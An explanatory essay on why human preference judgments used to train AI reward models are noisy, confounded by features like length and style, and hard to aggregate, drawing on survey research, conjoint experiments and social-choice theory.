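Reliability did vary between groups, and was often lower among younger, male and non-white respondents. This pattern was very similar in both samples. A group with more swapping error looks closer to 50/50 on everything, so comparisons between groups can mislead. When Clayton and colleagues corrected each group for its own error, about 82% of the differences between groups grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. For example, one study had reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants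 who work as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

### Is there a preference to recover?

*Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, the documentation for software that applies this correction, says that it "reveals true preferences". This is true only if people already had preferences and the errors are spread fairly evenly among them.

Suppose instead that half the respondents always repeat their answers and the other half flip coins. Reliability is again 75%. If 90% of the first half prefer A, the recorded share for A is 70%, and the correction raises it to 78%. But only 45% of all respondents prefer A, while 5% prefer B and 50% have no preference, so the corrected figure is wrong both for the whole group and for the half with a preference. Repeating one question can't reveal this split, but repeating several would show whether the same people keep contradicting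 themselves.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey respondents have no opinion on a question but answer it anyway. He called such answers non-attitudes. When he compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, the answers on some issues were so weakly related that they looked random. People answer without an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotators are also paid to answer, and a forced choice doesn't let them say that they have no view.

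Other people form reasons for their answers on the spot. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with bets. For example, when offered a 90% chance of winning $10 or a 10% chance of winning $90, both worth $9 on average, many people choose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. This is called a preference reversal. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the dollar amounts when they set a price.

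Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences in this way, from whatever the task makes prominent. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information, because it shows what the person cares about when the task draws attention to it. It can also be perfectly repeatable. Someone could choose the safe bet and price the risky one higher every time, yet no single ranking of the two bets would fit both answers. The annotators who favored dense AI responses when rating them and accurate ones when choosing may have done something similar.

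A third explanation comes from Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*. King also co-wrote the conjoint study. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer to a repeated two-way question. In a 1948 panel study, the figure was between 11% and 33%, so decades of better survey design don't appear to have helped. When Jenke and King improved the wording of four questions, answers became no steadier. Asking the same lead-in question before both showings, to bring the same considerations to mind, also made almost no difference.

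They conclude that much of the instability is randomness in how people decide. In one of eight experiments, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked for votes in four separate races. The best strategy is to pick A every time, but 45% of people didn't. Across all eight experiments, about half of the respondents departed from the best strategy similarly. Psychologists call one version of this probability matching, in which a person who thinks A has a 75% chance of being better picks A 75% of the time. She would contradict herself on 37.5% of repeated questions (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) without changing her mind.

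These experiments show that people can be inconsistent even when they know which answer is best for them. They are weaker evidence about why people waver in ordinary surveys, because some respondents may have split their votes to hedge or because voting for A four times felt like a trick. Jenke and King's argument against non-attitudes also concerns major political issues, on which people have had years to form a view, so it may not apply to raters comparing two poems they have just read.

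For reward modeling, the reason for the inconsistency affects whether developers should correct the data. Suppose every annotator picks A about 85% of the time. Reliability is then about 75%, and the corrected estimate is that 100% of them prefer A. That is right if the other 15% of choices were slips. But if each annotator leans toward A and sees some merit in B, the correction turns a moderate preference into a unanimous one, and the uncorrected 85% is the better number to train on.

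### Unstable ratings of AI responses

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets about AI. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' responses during live conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset consists of pairwise choices, so the researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

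By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both percentages are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses. In the other 71, the text was different, so the person may have had good reason to change the score. A robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, included 43,933 pairs in PRISM, of which 55% were inconsistent.

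The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that the prompts in four of those pairs differ in ways that matter. For instance, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks about teenagers. An annotator who rates the first as much more harmful is making a distinction, but her ratings count as inconsistent in the 35.7% figure.

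The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged them to be equivalent. Even for these pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It's hard to see that gap as a considered judgment. But on average, annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

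To find out why ratings are inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
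| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

A measurement artifact here is a rating that suggests the annotator misunderstood the task or didn't read the response. The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these examples don't show that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. They also can't show what the annotators were thinking. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any stable preference someone might hold about the content. Under that definition, it's almost inevitable that all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks were called non-attitudes. But PRISM's participants often saw several models' responses together, so someone who gave a friendly greeting 10 points may have been comparing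 it with a better one.

The paper's most worrying claim is that inconsistent annotators are also more lenient about harm. To measure inconsistency here, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means her ratings on the theme are about as scattered as her ratings in general. The more consistent annotators, those with below-median ratios, rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

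A high ratio can also come from distinguishing between requests on the same topic. For example, a question about how schools store grades and a request for a named pupil's home address both concern privacy. Someone who rates them 20 and 90 gets a high ratio, while someone who gives 90 or more to anything about privacy gets a low ratio and a high average. At least part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come from how the researchers measured inconsistency.

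The PluriHarms paper also reports that removing the more inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives different numbers. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators counted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, and the effect of removing inconsistent annotators is closer to 11%. Some of those changes would probably occur with any small group of annotators, because a few ratings can easily change the majority when a prompt's average rating is near 50.

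The changed verdicts may not be better than the original ones. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model to test whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve it, and they describe the question as open.

They respond to the objection that better noise models could handle all this, for example by giving each annotator her own error rate. They argue that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, keep a constructed preference but interpret it with care, and fix the task if the answer is an artifact. A single error rate treats all three alike. They add that ordinary noise models assume errors cancel out, whereas the errors in PluriHarms lean toward leniency. The first argument is good, even if the second rests on a doubtful measure. In the coin-flipper example, the correction went wrong because it applied one error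 rate to two kinds of people.

Inattention probably accounts for some of the contradictions, but better attention checks probably wouldn't remove most of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with the content and wording of the prompt. Clayton and colleagues also found little evidence that inattention explains low reliability. Still, someone who passes a check at the start may be skimming an hour later, and careless readers are more likely to be misled by wording.

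### Repeated choices between AI responses

The most direct measurement for pairs of AI responses comes from a very small sample. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 repeated pairs in total and favored the same response 68% of the time. The margin of error is at least 11 points either way, so the result is compatible with the 77% from conjoint experiments.

The participants were choosing between answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, so they knew the context and had some reason to care, which is usually not true of ordinary annotators. But they could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. If all the failures had been reversals, the swapping error t would be 0.20, and a 90% preference would appear as 74%. The true swapping error is presumably smaller.

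The developers responded by evaluating their reward model only on pairs in which people had called one option "much better", which left 291 of 821 judgments. That made the labels more trustworthy, but the model's reported accuracy of 72.8% applies only to these easier cases.

People may be more consistent when they don't have to say which response is better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19, and the average change was a third of a point or less. The sample is too small to be more than a hint, but it suggests that people can read two responses in much the same way twice and still change their minds about which they prefer.

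### Agreement with oneself and agreement with others

AI developers rarely measure whether annotators agree with themselves, but they often report how much annotators agree with one another. This agreement varies a lot with the task. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed only 56% of the time.

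Low agreement can mean that people have firm but opposite tastes, or that each person wavers. Researchers can distinguish the two only by asking the same people the same questions again. A developer could train different models for people with different tastes, but if each person wavers, there may be no stable difference to train on.

Swapping error alone can make people look more divided than they are. If 90% of annotators prefer A, two randomly chosen annotators share a preference 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With a reliability of 0.75, the recorded share for A falls to 78%, and recorded agreement between pairs of annotators falls to 66%. Taken at face value, that 66% implies that about a third of pairs have different preferences, when only 18% do.

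The same arithmetic lets us estimate a minimum for self-agreement from data without repeated questions. If people answer independently each time, two different annotators can't agree more often, on average, than annotators agree with themselves on the same pairs, because differences in taste reduce only the agreement between annotators, while inconsistency reduces both. According to *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, earlier research by Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed on about 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded. Those annotators would therefore have repeated at least about 81% of their own choices on those pairs, which is better than the conjoint average. But excluding ties removes many of the closest calls, and agreement was only about 63% with ties included.

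Ties also explain much of the disagreement in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas generated by AI systems. Two annotators gave the same verdict in 44% of cases but picked opposite winners in only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other picked a winner. If the task had forced a choice, the annotators who saw ties would have had to pick a winner, and some of them would probably have picked differently the next time.

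Annotators who understand "helpful" differently can all repeat their own choices, so high self-agreement doesn't show that they are judging what the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no test of consistency can detect this problem. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or checking whether different groups apply the criteria differently.

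## Which feature of a response decided the choice?

An annotator may pick the same reply about the cover letter every time she sees the pair, and the developer may still not know why. The winning reply is more honest than the other, but also longer, warmer and better laid out. The developer needs to know which of these qualities decided her choice, because training will strengthen whatever the reward model has learned to associate with winning.

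### Why ordinary pairs mix features together

A conjoint experiment can separate the effects of attributes because it combines them at random. In ordinary response pairs, features are correlated. For example, a model that gets more facts right may also write longer responses because it has more facts to include. In the invented example below, annotators care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate response 90% of the time, but the more accurate response is also the longer one in 70% of pairs.

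| Type of pair | Share of pairs | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more accurate | 70% | 90% |
| Longer response is less accurate | 30% | 10% |
| All pairs | 100% | 66% |

The last figure is the average of the other two, weighted by how common each type of pair is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The longer response wins 66% of comparisons, although nobody values length. A reward model that could measure length but not accuracy would score the longer response higher by ln(66/34), or 0.66, and training would then make responses longer without making them more accurate. If length had been randomized, the longer response would have been more accurate in half the pairs and would have won 50% of the time.

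### Measuring features afterward

The cheapest way to separate features is to use comparisons the developer already has. In the table, the more accurate response wins equally often whether it is the longer or the shorter one, so length adds nothing once we account for accuracy. A regression makes this kind of comparison for several features at once.

The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site's operators added style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

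P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each β is a chatbot's strength. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and each γ shows how much that difference helps. The operators divide each difference by the total for both answers, so twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

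Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a chatbot whose response led in length by one standard deviation would win 56% of contests against an equally strong chatbot. This effect was enough to change the ranking. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from sixth place to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

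The coefficients also depend on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as large as when length was included. Most of the apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers that contain them. An unmeasured factor could inflate the length coefficient in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes an answer both longer and better.

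An imperfect measure of the missing feature helps surprisingly little. Suppose the researcher in the invented example adds a fact-checking program's verdicts to the regression, and the program identifies the more accurate response 80% of the time. The false advantage of length falls only from 0.66 to 0.55. If the program is right 95% of the time, the false advantage is still 0.27.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone, using an AI model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. The page's examples suggest that correctness may be one reason for the second result. The sample "very negative" answer rightly dismisses a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while the sample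 "negative" answer complains about a puzzle's wording and then wrongly concludes that a girl with one sister has seven. These win rates don't adjust for correctness, so they can't show whether voters minded the tone.

Leaderboards have reason to control for style because developers can train models for it. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized to appeal to human voters, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). That version dropped in the ranking when LMArena controlled for style and tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long each response takes to load.

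But the corrections don't transfer automatically between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), from the same site under its current name, records that style affected votes on search results differently from votes on ordinary chat. The operators therefore went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for search while they studied the difference.

All these regressions can test only features that somebody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features:

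1. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using about four out of 32 learned features.
3. An AI model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if a second AI model can use it to recognize the feature in new pairs.
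4. For each feature, they estimate how much its presence changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

They applied this to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched 60% of the reasons annotators had written down, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

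| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena votes | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM, conversations about contested topics | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 points |
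| Reddit votes on advice | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |

The result on sustainability shows the risk of reading these effects as the annotators' values. Three quarters of the annotators described their politics as center or left, and Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Someone who asks for a cheap weekend away may reject a paragraph on eco-friendly hotels and still care about the environment. But a reward model could still learn to penalize responses about sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

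The method can also show which preferences a dataset can't reveal. If both responses to every question about religion are equally cautious, people's choices between them won't show whether they like caution. In PRISM, responses from 21 models differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses meant to express different values, and these differed much more in content.

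Still, the researchers say that the effects they estimate may not be causal. They estimate each feature's effect separately, holding only length constant, so the estimate for one feature can include the effects of others that occur with it. They also removed factual questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, which is the feature that caused the problem in the invented example.

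### Editing one feature at a time

A researcher can avoid much of the guesswork about which feature decided a choice by changing one feature of a response and seeing whether the judgment changes. AI models can make such edits easily, but they change other features too. For example, when asked to change the sentiment of a film review, they also correct its spelling.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each response twice, because a single rewrite can change more than the feature being tested. One test measures whether starting a review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't. The researchers first add typos to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scores −7.6. An AI model rewrites it to start with a consonant but also fixes the typos, unasked, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with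 a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The AI model then rewrites the new version to start with a vowel again, and this version also scores −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives a difference of zero, as expected.

The method found much smaller effects of length in widely used reward models than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Developers had designed one of these models to reduce length bias, but it improved less than it had seemed to and may have started to penalize complexity instead.

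Rewriting twice works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their effects on the score are additive. Spelling corrections fit these conditions well, but length does not, because shortening a response removes details, and a model that then lengthens it has to invent new ones or pad.

Reber and colleagues measured only reward models' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to make pairs that people judged too. For each of five features, they made 100 pairs in which one response had more of the feature, and collected three human judgments per pair. The majority of judges preferred the longer response in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For technical jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. People and reward models agreed much more closely about lists, which the reward models preferred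 in 89.5% of pairs. About 90 pairs per feature were usable, so the human figures have margins of error of up to 10 points. For vagueness, the judges were the researchers themselves.

Reward models choose jargon almost half the time, even though people seem to dislike it. The models' training data may explain why. In a sample of that data, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one response had any. Confounding would produce this result, because experts tend to use technical terms. Jargon therefore tends to accompany knowledge in ordinary pairs, but not in the edited pairs, where it was the only thing changed.

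However, the edited jargon was extreme. The paper's example adds "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" to a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight. Some people who rejected such text might have welcomed one or two technical terms. The example for length also changes other features. The longer version adds facts, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day, and replaces stronger muscles with "muscular fortification". A reader who rejects it may be objecting to the vocabulary rather than the length.

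It may be impossible to change a response's length without changing something else. A rewrite that adds words but no information tests whether people like padding, which most don't, while one that adds information tests whether they like the information. The 33.7% is therefore not evidence that people would reject a longer reply about a cover letter if it discussed two more of the letter's paragraphs.

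### Writing responses to a specification

A researcher can choose a set of attributes, as in a conjoint experiment, and tell a model to write responses that have them, instead of editing existing responses.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer authoritatively or hesitantly and, in separate conditions, in complex or simple language. Different groups of crowd workers rated the responses for quality, marked their errors, and judged how assertive and complex they sounded. To find out how many errors there really were, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

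The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive responses. They also thought the hesitant responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. A confident tone therefore affected whether people noticed errors as well as how much they liked a response.

The instructions had side effects, though. Asking for hesitant answers raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The main results exclude refusals, but the remaining hesitant answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. People found responses in simple language less assertive. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, so they were not ideal judges of the true error rate.

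Newer work supports part of this finding. In the table above, people chose uncertain responses less often in Anthropic's dataset and definitive answers more often on Reddit. But in PRISM, where participants discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, they chose definitive opinions less often. People seem to dislike being told confidently what to believe, though they like confident advice about what to do. These figures measure only which response people chose, so they don't show that confidence made errors harder to spot. Tripathi and colleagues' result is closer to the original finding, but it comes from AI judges rather than people. The judges often switched to a losing response once it sounded more assertive.

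Asking annotators to rate accuracy separately from overall quality doesn't solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that answered a different question. Annotators should have marked these down for relevance but not for factual accuracy, which the instructions told them to judge regardless of the request. They marked the responses down for both. Annotators who have decided that a response is bad apparently find faults in it that aren't there.

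Hosking and colleagues varied one feature at a time and collected ratings. A full conjoint design would vary several at once and ask people to choose. For feedback on cover letters, a researcher might specify four attributes:

- 150 or 350 words
- warm or neutral phrasing
- paragraphs or a list
- a correct or an incorrect statement about what employers expect

These make 16 possible specifications. For each letter, the researcher draws two at random, has a model write both replies, and asks an annotator to choose. The replies differ in length in about half the pairs, and in those pairs the longer one is no more likely to be correct. To detect that annotators choose one version of an attribute 55% of the time instead of 50%, the researcher needs about 780 pairs that differ in that attribute, or 1,560 in all. The same 1,560 pairs are enough for all four attributes, because each attribute differs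 in about half of them.

The researcher still has to check that the replies follow their specifications, but discarding those that don't could bring the confounding back. If the model can't write a warm reply to a terrible letter, the remaining warm replies will be about better letters. Comparing replies by what the model was told to write avoids this, although it measures the effect of the instruction, including anything else the instruction changed. Giving the model the same list of points to make in every reply would reduce those side effects.

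### The rest of the response changes the effect

Randomizing a feature reveals only its average effect, which depends on the mix of other features in the experiment. Suppose a friendly opening raises a correct reply's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points but lowers an incorrect reply's chance by 6, because cheerfulness makes the mistake more annoying. If half the replies are incorrect, the average effect of friendliness is 4 points. If one in ten is incorrect, it is 12 points.

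Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai made this point about conjoint experiments in 2022. Researchers usually give every value of every attribute the same chance of appearing, so unusual combinations count as much as common ones. The AMCE (the attribute's effect averaged over all the combinations) can therefore differ from the effect among real candidates. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai recommend drawing profiles in realistic proportions or reweighting the results afterward.

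A developer who follows this advice has to decide which responses are realistic. The proportions change with every new model, so an estimate made when a third of answers contained mistakes may be badly out of date for a model that seldom makes any. They also depend on the prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, jargon and lists with one-sentence questions, for which a short answer is often best. People who want help planning a wedding might have preferred the longer response much more often.

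The researcher can estimate such interactions directly, for example by checking whether length matters more when the reply is correct. But detecting a 5-point difference between the effects in two halves of the data takes four times as many response pairs as detecting a 5-point effect overall, and even four attributes have six possible two-way interactions.

### Features that people notice only in a test

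An edited pair also changes what people look at. When two responses are identical except that one has a list, people can only judge the list. Even a slight preference for lists can then decide the choice, so people can choose the response with a given feature in 90% of edited pairs even if that feature hardly affects their choices between ordinary responses.

Reward models preferred the response with a list in 89.5% of edited pairs, and people did so about as often, but in the training data the structured response had won only 65.5% of the pairs where just one response had structure. These results are compatible because responses in ordinary pairs also differ in accuracy, relevance and tone, which often outweigh the list. Differences unrelated to a feature can pull its win rate toward 50%, but not past it. The reversal for jargon, which won 54.4% of ordinary pairs and 20.9% of edited ones,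 therefore needs another explanation, such as confounding, the extreme wording or a difference between the two groups of judges.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable to annotators. Their instructions may have added to this by asking annotators to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the responses and to justify each choice in writing. People who have to give a reason will look for a difference they can easily name, such as the use of a list.

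In Fu and Li's model, an attribute gets more weight when fewer others compete with it, so a feature gets the most weight when it is the only difference between a pair. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people's attention fell markedly as the number of attributes grew. They also cite a field experiment in which demand fell by 8% when a shop displayed prices with tax included, although customers paid the same amount at the till as before. Shoppers evidently care about tax when they see it, but an experiment that always shows them the tax would not accurately measure how they behave in an ordinary shop.

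How much this matters depends on the purpose. Fu and Li argue that a test of a theory may need only the right direction of an effect, while a policymaker who wants to know how much the effect is worth needs the right size. A developer can learn a good deal from edited pairs about whether people dislike padding, but one who has to trade length against accuracy should measure how much each counts using pairs in which both vary.

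### When is liking a feature a bias?

Even if a study establishes that length or warmth makes people choose a response, whether that is a bias depends partly on what the annotators were asked to judge. Any influence of warmth is an error if they were asked which reply is more accurate, but warmth is a good reason to choose a reply if they were asked which one they would rather receive. When they are asked which reply is better or more helpful, as they usually are, warmth could be either a source of error or a good reason.

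Some influences are biases under any of these questions. One is the side of the screen an answer appears on, since nobody wants an answer for that reason. In 2026 Arena found that some of its voters favored whichever answer appeared on the left, and it added a term to its ranking model to remove the effect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the human majority as the standard, so they count a reward model as biased when it favors a feature more than people do. By that standard, the reward models were biased toward length but not toward lists. Yet the researchers tried to correct both in the same way, by adding training examples in which the response with the extra feature always lost. For lists, the reward models' disagreement with people then rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs. The study was too small to rule out chance, but training against a feature people like could hardly be expected to bring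 the models closer to them.

The human majority can't be the standard when the people may be mistaken. One annotator might choose the longer reply about the cover letter because she takes its length as a sign that it is more thorough. If both replies make the same points, she is mistaken. Another annotator might choose it because she finds short feedback curt. She would choose it again after learning that it contains nothing extra, so she doesn't seem mistaken.

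Annotators might choose longer replies because they take length as a sign of thoroughness, or for some other reason. To find out which, a researcher can show all participants the same pairs of replies and give a random half a note saying, truthfully, that both replies in each pair contain the same advice. If the longer reply wins 65% of the time without the note and 50% with it, people were using length as a sign of thoroughness. If it still wins 65% with the note, they like longer replies for some other reason. The note could also draw attention to length, so the comparison works better if some pairs carry a similar note about another feature.

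Annotators' choices about format seem to reflect taste more than error. In the Community Alignment data, paragraphs were much less popular than lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that learns only the average preference will favor the format those annotators like less.

Warmth is harder to isolate because it can change what a reply says. "You have good material here, and the opening undersells it" makes roughly the same point as "The opening is weak", and someone who prefers the first may like being treated kindly or may find it easier to act on. If the warm reply doesn't mention the weak opening, preferring it also means preferring not to be told, and the preference doesn't show whether that serves the person.

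Even if an annotator likes the longer reply for its own sake, her choice may not predict what a user who needs to send a letter would choose. She has to read both replies anyway, so picking the shorter one saves her no time.

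## Whose preferences does the average represent?

Even if a developer knew which features each annotator liked, annotators would still like different ones, and a reward model gives each response only one score. Suppose annotators compare three replies about a cover letter: a gentle one (X), a balanced one (Y) and a blunt one (Z). They all have firm preferences and never misclick, so none of their disagreement is noise. Sixty percent rank the replies X, Y, Z from best to worst. The other 40% dislike empty reassurance and rank them Y, Z, X.

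Most people prefer the gentle reply to both the balanced one and the blunt one. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the balanced reply wins more comparisons overall, because everybody prefers it to the blunt one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then put the balanced reply 0.31 above the gentle one, and the gentle one 1.24 above the blunt one.

| Pair | People who choose the first reply | Model's prediction |
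|---|---|---|
| Gentle or balanced | 60% | 42% |
| Gentle or blunt | 60% | 78% |
| Balanced or blunt | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that the gentle reply will lose to the balanced one, although 60% of people choose the gentle one. No set of scores can match all three rows. Scores that fit the first two rows would make the balanced and blunt replies equal, since each loses to the gentle one 60% of the time, but nobody thinks they are equal.

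The scores do reproduce each reply's average. The balanced reply wins 40% of its comparisons with the gentle one and 100% with the blunt one, which averages 70%. The model's 58% and 82% also average 70%. This holds for any number of responses, provided that each can have its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often:

average over B of 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))) = average over B of P(A beats B)

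The left side rises with A's score, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score. Voting theorists call the average win rate the Borda count. It is 70% for the balanced reply, 60% for the gentle one and 20% for the blunt one.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament players. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF, where the reward model has no information about how annotators differ.

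### Majorities and vote shares

Conjoint experiments average preferences in the same way, and political scientists have argued about what the result means. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference, even when every respondent is rational. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces that paper's example of five voters and four candidates.

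| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. But if every candidate runs against every other candidate once, men win 47% of the votes available to them and women win 53%, so the AMCE of being a man is −6.7 percentage points. The AMCE stays negative if we leave out contests between two men or two women, as Ganter proposes, because men win only 45% of the votes against women.

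The three voters care mainly about party, and being a man moves a candidate up their rankings by one place on average. The other two rank every woman above every man, so being a woman moves a candidate up their rankings by two places on average. Added across voters, that is three places in favor of men and four in favor of women, so the average favors women.

As Imai summarizes the reply, Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defend the AMCE as an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. He concludes that the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about how useful it is for studying elections. A good argument for the defense is that real candidates differ in many ways at once, so an attribute that nearly everyone prefers, but only as a tiebreaker, has little effect on elections. Counting the people who prefer it would overstate its importance.

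However, a larger share of the vote doesn't always help a candidate win. In the example, a Republican woman gets 80% of the votes against Democrats on average, and a Republican man gets 60%. Her advantage would matter if seats were proportional to votes, but in a contest with one winner, either Republican would beat both Democrats.

Vote share is a less natural goal for a chatbot. A user normally receives one reply and never sees the others, so she cares how good that reply is for her, not how many of them it would have beaten.

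### What the scores can't show about how much people care

The Borda count depends on ranks, so it can fail to reflect large differences in how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users are in this group, information about the grant loses 80% of comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 below that of other content. Suppose the information wastes one unit of attention for each of these users but is worth 20 units to each of the others. Including it would then benefit users by 3.2 units on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1).

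Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The comparisons do recover it if differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest for responses that matter far more to some people than to others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how poorly training on pairwise choices can serve a population in the worst case. Each person in their model values every response between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how closely her choices follow those values. At β = 5, she picks a response worth 1 to her over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time. Even so, if each person makes only one comparison, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the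 best possible average value. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least twice as bad as that of the best possible method, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model can make it far worse. These figures describe the least favorable populations, so they don't measure how much typical users lose.

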